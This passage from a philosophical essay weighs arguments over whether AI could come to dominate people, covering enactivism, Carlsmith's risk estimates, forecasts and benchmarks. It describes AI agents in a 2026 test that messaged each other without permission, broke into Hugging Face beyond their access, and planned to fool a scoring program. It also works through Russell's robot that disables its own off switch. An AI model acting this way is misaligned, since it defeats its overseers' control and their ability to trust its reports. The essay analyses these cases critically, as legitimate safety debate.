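so "thousands" is about right on this measure. It is a generous measure for the machine, though. The first number is a limit on what the weights can hold, taken from models nearly a thousand times smaller, and experiments on remembering text and pictures say little about skills such as walking or playing the violin.

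Digital systems are also not better learners in every respect. They hold more retrievable facts per connection, as Hinton told Pelley, but he told Valence that people still learn better from limited data. In the same interview he called GPT-4 "a not very good expert at everything". D2 is therefore true if it is about breadth. A chatbot can answer a range of questions on tax law, Greek literature and car repair that no single person could, even if a specialist would beat it in each field.

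### Knowledge that never reached the training data

Pooling spreads only what at least one copy has had a chance to learn. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular circumstances of time and place. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. The shipper could easily tell someone which ships they are, so this knowledge is not tacit. But it may not be recorded anywhere, and it will be out of date next week.

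Other knowledge belongs to an institution. No single person in a hospital knows how to carry out a whole liver transplant. The surgeons, the blood bank, the ambulance service and the office that matches donors with patients each know their own part, and the transplant depends on how they work together. Someone who copied every manual in the building would not have a transplant service. Besides knowledge, she would also lack the legal authority to request an organ.

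These limits are real, but they can change. Companies now keep much of their local knowledge in emails, calendars and databases, and an agent with access to these can read all of it. An agent that can read a shipping company's messages may know about more half-empty steamers than any employee does. Hayek thought that no central planner could gather such knowledge, partly because it was too scattered and changed too quickly for anyone to pass on in time. That difficulty shrinks as people record more of this knowledge in files that an agent can read immediately. What an agent can learn this way depends largely on the access people give it, so people retain some control over D2.

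### Whether knowing more means being able to do more

D3 assumes that everyone can be ranked by how much they know. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, raised a problem with this to Hinton after his lecture there. She said she could interest him without being smarter than him, just by knowing something he didn't or by looking at a problem in a way he found interesting. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she was wondering whether the best AI systems might side with people for this reason. Her remark also applies to conflict. A caretaker who knows where to find the only key has power over a visiting professor who knows far more about everything else.

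Hinton thinks breadth of knowledge is itself an advantage. He told Valence that he had asked GPT-4, before it had access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both involve chain reactions. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster. Hinton thinks models find such analogies because they have to fit many facts into comparatively few weights, and facts with the same structure can share weights. A model may therefore have found a similarity between something in Greek literature and something in quantum mechanics that no person has read enough to notice.

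This is plausible, and it would make pooled knowledge more useful than the same knowledge held separately. But analogies only suggest what might be true. If a model proposes a thousand of them, someone still has to find out which are true, and where that takes a year of experiments, the experiments limit how fast knowledge grows.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a more general objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain solves problems only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. A clever child who grew up alone in the wilderness would not reinvent mathematics. Chollet also reasoned that if a powerful brain were enough to bring power, the people with the highest IQs would run the world, but most of them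 lead fairly ordinary lives.

Landgrebe and Smith report in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that Chollet also appealed to a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, it states that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three digits if each digit is 0 or 1. Any rule for guessing the third digit from the first two will be right for exactly four of them. Chollet concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to particular problems.

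The theorem offers people little protection, because it applies equally to them. Humans dominate chimpanzees because they are better at enough of the problems that actually arise, even though they are not better at all possible ones.

Chollet's point about culture is more important, but it now supports both sides. He was surely right that human power comes mostly from accumulated tools, writing and cooperation. In 2017 he could treat these as things a machine would lack, but language models have since absorbed a large part of written culture, and companies connect them to the tools. His observation about IQ is also less reassuring than it looks, because even the cleverest person has one body and 24 hours in a day, while a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. He was also arguing against an intelligence explosion, in which a machine rapidly and repeatedly improves itself,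 and a system could gain a great deal of power without one.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reached a similar view from research on embodied cognition. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies in thinking about AI, and the fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. People who accept this idea estimate when machines will match humans by comparing the machines' computing power with the brain's. Mitchell argued that human intelligence seems closely connected to emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that nobody knows whether these can be separated. She therefore doubted that engineers could build a purely rational machine that pursues whatever goal they give it.

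Mitchell's argument is good evidence that a human-like mind would need more than stored knowledge. It is a weaker reply to D3, because that premise does not require a human-like mind. A chess program has no desires or sense of self and still beats everyone at chess. Mitchell could answer that ruling people, unlike chess, does not take place in a closed world. The dispute would then be about how much of the world resembles chess.

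### Could a machine model the world well enough to rule it?

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, think they can settle that dispute with mathematics. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches human intelligence or copes with the human world about as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith argue as follows:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
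2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

They add that a machine on its way to superintelligence would need human help at first, so it would have to be able to persuade people. They claim that only an AGI could do this, and they compare the hope of building an AGI to the hope of building a perpetual motion machine. They conclude that people have nothing to fear from runaway machines.

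They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, one whose behaviour nobody can predict from averages or from its last few states. A conversation is an example. What someone says next may depend on a joke from an hour ago, and no collection of past conversations is a fair sample of future ones, because people keep saying new things.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody yet knows how to model such systems, not that nobody ever could. He contrasts their argument with Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They examine known methods, find them inadequate, and note that physicists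 such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought a breakthrough impossible. Rapaport points out that people who lived before the invention of calculus could not have imagined that breakthrough either.

Rapaport also denies that an AGI would need a perfect model. People are complex systems who deal with a complex world using partial and often mistaken ideas of how it works. To be useful, a self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't have to be provably safe. He adds in parentheses that an AGI that mishandled emergencies or missed puns might still "rule the world".

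That parenthesis contains the best answer to the book's title. No ruler has had a mathematical model that predicted his subjects' behaviour. Dictators take power with a rough idea of who will obey them, and some stay in power for decades while ruining the economy. A machine that sought power would likewise only need to do better than its opponents.

Later evidence also counts against the first step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Nobody built language models by emulating a brain, yet the models hold the kind of conversation that Landgrebe and Smith thought no machine could. They could reply that the models still lack the general competence of a crow, which can look after itself in the wild. Crows do have that advantage, but a system can be dangerous without it. Even Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT only appeared to understand, and he expected an AGI to need symbolic programs as well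 as language models.

Something survives of the argument from complexity. In many complex systems a small error grows exponentially. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, so that after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

where e₀ is the error in the first measurements. A forecaster who measures the weather a thousand times more accurately can predict it only 2 × log₂1,000, or about 20, days further ahead. If wars and elections behave at all like this, knowing thousands of times more would bring only a modest gain in foresight. This counts against D3 as a general rule. However, someone who can act repeatedly doesn't need to see so far ahead. The fielder in Chapman's example catches the ball by adjusting her run, without predicting where it will land, and a system that could watch events and respond within seconds might compensate for poor forecasts in the same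 way.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

Researchers have tested part of D3 directly by studying whether a language model's knowledge lets people do things they otherwise could not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use language models, while the other could use the internet but no language models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Models had scored well on written tests about such work, which led to fears that they would give amateurs an expert's skills.

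| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in completing the workflow was about four people against five, which is no evidence that the models helped or hindered. The difference in growing cells was larger but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with language models did better at four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

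That range includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. So few people in either group completed the workflow that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced with better ones.

The gap between the written tests and the bench matters for D3. Most of the knowledge the models showed on the tests did not become an ability in the people who consulted them. Similarly, Ryle's chess player had excellent advice available and could still play badly. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice the sign that an experienced technician would describe to the model, and the model can't see the cells unless somebody sets up a camera.

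The trial tested how much power a model gives an untrained user, but the domination argument is about the system's own power. To get laboratory work done, a system could hire a technician who already had the skill, or use a robot. It would then need money, access and a plausible reason for the request more than a way to teach.

Software has no such gap. An agent that writes a program and runs it has acted, because the text it wrote makes the computer do something. If the program fails, an error message arrives within seconds, often with the line at fault, and the agent can try again, whereas cells take days to die and leave no message. Placing an order, moving money between accounts and sending a persuasive letter are similar, since the right text from someone with the right permissions completes the act. People also use programs to control a good deal of physical machinery, from warehouses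 to power stations. D3 is therefore most plausible where text takes effect without a skilled hand and mistakes show up quickly and with little effort, and least plausible where someone has to handle materials, wait for results or win the trust of people who can refuse.

### A version of the fear without the theory

The domination argument does not need a count of how much anyone knows. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for a similar conclusion from what systems would be able to do. He considered systems with three properties:

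- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models they plan with are reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining power over people.

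He then estimated the probability of six claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems that people use will seek power in such ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65%).
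5. This will go on until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

Multiplying the estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% the following year. The numbers are his own judgements, and small disagreements add up. Someone who lowered each of them by a third would get less than half of one per cent.

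None of the six claims requires knowledge to consist of representations, or to be something that systems store and copy. The copying and pooling that Hinton describes could make the first and fifth claims more likely, but as facts about computers. The definitions of planning and awareness do mention models of the world, and a strict opponent of representations would object to that wording. She could replace it with a description of behaviour, so that a system counts as strategically aware if it reliably acts like someone who knows what power is good for. The danger would be just as great, because a fraudulent program can take a company's money whether or not it has an inner model of a bank.

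The same holds for Hinton's own argument if we drop the word "knowledge" from it. Developers can copy a model's abilities by copying its weights, they can train it on far more material than anyone could read, and some of the resulting abilities bring power. Hinton says he believes that such systems understand and even, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that they are already conscious. None of these three claims depends on either belief.

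An enactivist can therefore accept Carlsmith's account of what the systems could do while denying that they know anything. She has more reason to dispute his fourth claim, because she doubts that something with no life of its own to maintain could seek power.

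## Whether a system without a living body can seek control

Premise D4 of the domination argument is that systems with goals will use their power to gain control. Many enactivists doubt it because they think only living things have goals of their own. If they are right, an AI system could know far more than people and still have no interest in ruling them.

### Goals that come from staying alive

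The enactive argument starts from precariousness, the condition of a being that falls apart unless it keeps acting to maintain itself:

1. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for the system itself.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system itself only if it has to keep itself in existence by what it does.
3. Programs do not keep themselves in existence.
4. Therefore programs have no goals of their own.
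5. Only something with goals of its own can want to rule.
6. Therefore programs cannot want to rule.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defends the first four steps in detail. A living cell's main goal is to keep producing itself, as the bacterium does when it feeds on sugar, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's goals come from the people who wrote its instructions, chose its data and set its training target. Jaeger concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

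One objection to step 3 is that a programmer could simulate a cell that maintains itself. Jaeger accepts that this is possible but denies that the simulation would be alive. A cell's DNA specifies the enzymes that read it, so the cell's "software" builds its "hardware", whereas no program builds the processor it runs on. Engineers deliberately separate software from hardware so that anyone can store, erase and reload a program without changing how it performs.

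A harder case for step 3 is an agent that earns money to rent the servers it runs on. It would stop running if it stopped earning. Jaeger could answer that the agent still doesn't make its own parts. That may settle whether the agent is alive, but it wouldn't make the agent any easier to shut down.

Step 2 is also open to doubt, because people often have goals that work against their survival, as a hunger striker does. An enactivist can reply that the hunger striker has such a goal only because she is a living being who first had needs. But if a goal can conflict with survival this much, the enactivist has to explain why training could not produce a goal in a system that never had to survive.

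Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a conclusion similar to Jaeger's by testing language models against three conditions for being an autonomous agent. A model fails the first because it does not produce itself through its activity, and the second because it does not generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails the third, which requires an agent to be the lasting source of its interactions with its surroundings. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks".

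Step 5 connects the argument to the fear of AI. SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?* (2016) quotes with approval a passage in which the science writer Michael Chorost states this step in terms of feeling. Chorost wrote that an AI would have to want some outcome to threaten humanity. When people resisted, it would have to imagine ways of fighting back and want to carry them out.

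### Elephants and the drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected the fear for a different reason. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among primates, intelligence helped an animal gain rank, and rank helped it have offspring. But intelligence, like horns, only provides the means to a goal and does not create a wish to dominate.

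Zador and LeCun cite other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species sometimes fight over females, so Zador and LeCun think that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

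This argument doesn't depend on what life is. Zador and LeCun accept that a machine can pursue whatever goals people set for it, and claim only that a wish to dominate won't appear by accident. The elephant example shows that an animal can be intelligent without seeking to dominate others, but it doesn't show that only a drive to dominate leads one species to take control from another. Farmers who drain a marsh, for example, take it from the frogs without wanting to rule them.

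A model could also acquire such behaviour without evolving. Language models learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve and who write a great deal about power and survival. A model trained to continue that writing may learn to produce plans for gaining power, whether or not it has anything resembling an instinct.

### Fetching the coffee

The main reply to both arguments is that control is useful for reaching almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any objective would tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevented this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He agrees with Zador and LeCun that intelligence does not determine a system's final goals, but he thinks that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which a system pursues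 because they help it reach its final goals.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates this with a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing so. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, that someone will switch the robot off on the way with probability p, and that disabling the switch takes effort worth c. The expected values are

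- 1 − p if the robot leaves the switch alone, and
- 1 − c if it disables the switch.

The robot will therefore disable the switch whenever p exceeds c. If p is 0.05 and c is 0.01, it compares 0.95 for leaving the switch alone with 0.99 for disabling it, and so disables it. The calculation includes no term for fear or a wish to survive.

Russell put this example to LeCun in an online discussion of the article. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards. His first point is right about errands, but many useful tasks, such as keeping a company's computers running, have no end. Adding safeguards is also harder than it sounds. If the designer adds a penalty k for disabling the switch, the robot will disable it only when p is greater than c + k. A penalty of 0.5 is enough in the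 example above. But if someone walks towards the switch and p rises to 1, p is greater than c + k, which is 0.51, and the robot disables the switch anyway. A penalty of 1 would prevent that, but the robot might still lock the door to the switch room if the designer forgot to penalise that as well.

Russell and his colleagues have proposed making the robot unsure of what its owner wants. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the coffee, which would then be worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that her doctor has told her to give it up, which would make it worth −10. If the robot disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is

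0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it leaves the switch alone, she will stop it in the bad case, and the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot now does better by letting its owner switch it off, provided that she knows what she wants. Whether a machine resists its owner therefore depends on its objective and on what it is unsure about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation may be useful to a system that is neither conscious nor hostile, but that this doesn't mean that every capable AI must seek power.

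The calculations also assume a machine that compares expected values, but nobody builds a language model that way. Training rewards some outputs over others, which gives the model tendencies. Only tests can show whether those tendencies amount to a stable objective that the model will pursue by any available means.

### Two meanings of "goal"

Jaeger and Russell could agree on everything about the coffee robot's behaviour. Its owner gave it its objective, it would not suffer from being switched off, and it gets no benefit from the coffee. In Jaeger's sense it has no goal of its own, but it still disables its off switch. When Russell says the robot has a goal, he means that it selects whichever actions lead to a certain outcome, wherever the goal came from.

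The two sides therefore address different claims at step 5. The enactive argument is that a program cannot *want* to rule, whereas the fear is that a program might *act* in ways that take control away from people. Someone can accept all six steps and still expect the robot to disable its switch. D4 needs goals in Russell's sense, but it mentions only "systems with goals", which invites the confusion. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and some ability to choose among tasks. Russell's example is no evidence that the robot is an agent in Jaeger's sense or that it cares about the coffee.

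Some enactivists see that their view offers limited comfort. Barandiaran and Almendros warn against accounts that dismiss language models and treat people taking them too seriously as the main danger. They argue that such accounts overlook the models' real capabilities and the risks they pose.

The two sides can still disagree, because Jaeger also makes claims about behaviour. He argues that a program operates in a "small world", in which people have defined every problem in advance, and that it can affect anything outside only through people. He therefore considers it extremely unlikely that an artificial general intelligence with aims contrary to ours would escape the environment its makers had set up. If programs were confined in this way, people would be fairly safe from them whatever "goal" means.

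### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software and must retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting one particular weakness. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and the agents were supposed to work alone.

Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages without permission. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

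Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the hidden answers by another route, but they believed the scoring program would check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. The scoring program did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

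Both reports indicate that the agents were trying to pass a test, but they differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think stealing answers mattered less than understanding the scoring.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." These later reports contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents did not know they were hacking and may not have thought of it as cheating.

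An enactivist can point out that people supplied every goal in this case. OpenAI set the tasks, and the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that the main model was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". The agents also did not behave as if they were trying to stay alive. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, and a number crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. Living things sacrifice themselves too, however, which weakens this last point. Jaeger mentions such cases and explains most of them by the benefit to offspring and relatives.

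Someone who accepts Russell's argument will say that the agents treated access to other people's computers as an instrumental goal. OpenAI similarly says that some agents began to pursue access and information that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". One agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. A system that valued control for its own sake would have had no reason to stop there.

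The agents differed somewhat from the coffee robot, though. An agent that pursued only its own score would not have given up its run for the others. OpenAI says that agents adopted goals from one another and that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks. It had trained its models to work together in some settings, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. The agents' goals had changed, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than the robot's.

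The incident most weakens Jaeger's claim about confinement. People had built the networks the agents used, but nobody approved the messages or the attack, and OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Jaeger's reasons were supposed to apply to any program on a digital computer, even if he could say that he was writing about artificial general intelligence, which these agents may not have been.

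The case is much more limited as evidence for D4. To complete a task, agents took access that nobody had given them, but the case does not show any of them trying to control people or to keep that access once it stopped being useful. Even when agents planned to alter the records of their own actions, the investigators found that they meant to fool the scoring program, not people. The setting was also unusual, because the test asked for break-ins and many of its tasks had no legitimate solution. The METR and Redwood investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

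One of the investigators nonetheless calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. That seems fair as a judgement about safeguards, because the agents had got out whether or not they wanted anything.

### Machines built to maintain themselves

If machines are safe because they have nothing at stake, giving them something at stake should make them less safe. Some researchers want to move in that direction for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) urge AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas, including autonomy. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

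Rafiee and Sutton distinguish between whether a system evaluates its own behaviour as it goes along and whether it supplies the standard for that evaluation. A program that learns from labelled photographs does neither, because people tell it which answers are right. A thermostat-like controller keeps comparing the current state with a target, but somebody else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can judge a whole course of action by its results, though the rewards still come from outside. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that autonomy in the full enactive sense "remains unrealized", and they ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. They suggest it could mean maintaining the state of its battery, the condition of its hardware, or the skills it has learned.

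They don't discuss danger, but their three candidates would carry different risks. Robot vacuum cleaners already keep their batteries charged, which is fairly harmless. A robot that protects its hardware might treat a person with a screwdriver as a threat. A system that protects its learned skills could be the most troublesome, because developers correct a model's faults by retraining it, which changes what it has learned.

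Self-maintenance would also undermine Russell's remedy. His robot's goal is to achieve what its owner wants, and it leaves its off switch alone because her decision whether to use it is evidence of what she wants. A machine that measures success by its own survival has no such reason, because being switched off counts as failure whatever she wants. Its reason to resist would also remain after any errand was finished.

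A self-maintaining machine would not necessarily try to rule. Cows maintain themselves without seeking power over farmers, and a machine that depended on people for repairs would have a reason to stay on good terms with them. It might also lack the advantages that make Hinton fear digital systems. If a machine fully met Jaeger's conditions, nobody could separate its software from its hardware, so nobody could copy it as a file. Its knowledge would die with it, as in the mortal devices that Hinton describes. An ordinary program trained to preserve itself would be more worrying. It would not be alive by Jaeger's standard, but it could run on thousands of machines at once.

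## How the forecasts of both sides have fared

Many of the forecasts that both sides made about what machines would or would not do can now be checked. Those who thought a digital computer could think usually gave dates for their predictions, while their critics usually said that machines would never do certain things.

### Forecasts with a date

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. He also suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, so he didn't assume that programmers would have to write down everything the machine knew.

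Turing (1951) gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a BBC radio programme on which Polanyi was a regular panellist. He argued that if thinking machines are possible, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Eventually, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Hinton's argument about immortal, communicating machines is a more detailed version of this. Turing set no date in the talk, but *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him as saying that same year that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

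Herbert Simon was much less cautious. In an email, Simon (1998) recalled that he and Newell had made four predictions at a 1957 meeting of operations researchers and published them the next year. Within ten years, a computer would

- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it,
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and
- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value,

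and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. The text in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) shows that Simon was extrapolating from what computers could already do. One designed small electric motors, another played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of misconceptions about the field, quotes both and objects that nobody can properly evaluate a prediction about something undefined. This objection is fair to the part of Minsky's sentence that is usually quoted, but the full sentence is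 a little more definite because it adds that few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm.

### Forecasts of what will never happen

Masi lists two mistaken predictions by Dreyfus, that computers would never master chess or face recognition. The record on chess is less clear. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess and noted that Simon's deadline was two years away. He lost to an MIT program in 1967 and maintained afterwards that he had only been describing the programs of the time. Still, his argument that experts don't follow rules gave readers good reason to expect a limit on how well programs could play.

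In 2025 *Nature* published a letter titled "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence". Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* attributes it to Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson. You On AI Field Guide's *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)* lists three other people alongside Thompson, but the first list is more credible because Noë and Thompson had recently written the reply to Yildirim and Paul together. According to Daily Philosophy, the letter argues that human intelligence has a biological foundation that language models cannot replicate, and that they will never reach general intelligence without bodies.

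Another forecast of "never" rests on a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. They prove that any method that can do this in general needs resources that grow astronomically as situations become more complex. The proof applies to methods that must work for every possible pattern of behaviour. Actual human behaviour may be much easier to learn, and a machine could surpass people at physics without behaving like them.

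Other critics say that AI cannot produce new theories. In 2024 Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argued that a language model draws on past writing, so one trained on the texts of Galileo's time would have reproduced his opponents' views. Technosphere's *The limits of knowledge in AI* (2026) claims that the knowledge current models can generate is limited in principle, partly because much knowledge is not available online. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks, more cautiously, whether human minds have some special ingredient that allowed people to invent quantum mechanics.

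Some critics have become less certain. The full title of *What Artificial Intelligence Is Missing* (2025) said that AI "cannot attain it" under current paradigms. The journal version, published six months later as *What Artificial Intelligence May Be Missing* (2026), replaced "cannot" with "is unlikely to".

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950): a computer does well at the imitation game | About 2000 | Came true about 25 years late |
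| Turing (1951): machines take control | Probably within a thousand years, if at all | Has not happened |
| Simon (1957): a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| Simon (1957): a computer finds and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Has probably come true, decades late |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed, most clearly for manual work |
| Minsky (1967): artificial intelligence substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed; people dispute whether it is solved now |
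| Dreyfus, as Masi reports him: no mastery of chess or faces | Never | Wrong on both |
| *Nature* letter (2025): no human-level intelligence | Never | Depends on the definition |
| Felin and Holweg (2024): no new theories | Never | Not yet refuted |

Simon's other two forecasts are harder to score. Many psychologists now write their theories as programs, though most do not. Songs made with AI have reached the charts, but Simon predicted that critics would approve of such music.

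### Chess, conversation and benchmarks

According to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, the best chess programs of 1968 played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov lost, attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of modelling human thought. But Deep Blue hardly modelled human thought, and won by examining about 200 million positions a second. Simon's forecast about chess therefore came true without supporting his theory of how people think.

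The same is true of Turing's game. In March 2025, researchers found that interrogators judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, Erika Johnson reports for the University of California. The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. Turing had expected a machine to need a memory of about a billion binary digits to keep interrogators to 70%. Even the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 can hold more than that by either estimate of capacity.

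Scores have also risen quickly on tests that researchers designed to be hard. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard surrounding program and 99.9% with one that used memory features OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models. The gap between the two scores shows how much a result can depend on the software around the model.

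FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the set, because the research group Epoch AI had corrected errors and cut the number of problems from 50 to 43.

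METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours, about 270 times as long, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The figure also does not mean that a model can replace a person for two working days, since most of the tasks involve software and somebody has to check the results of a model that fails half the time.

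### Hundreds of theorems

Simon predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" an important theorem. In 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for some sixty years, but people, not the program, had come up with the conjecture. The best evidence that his forecast has come true is more recent and much less certain.

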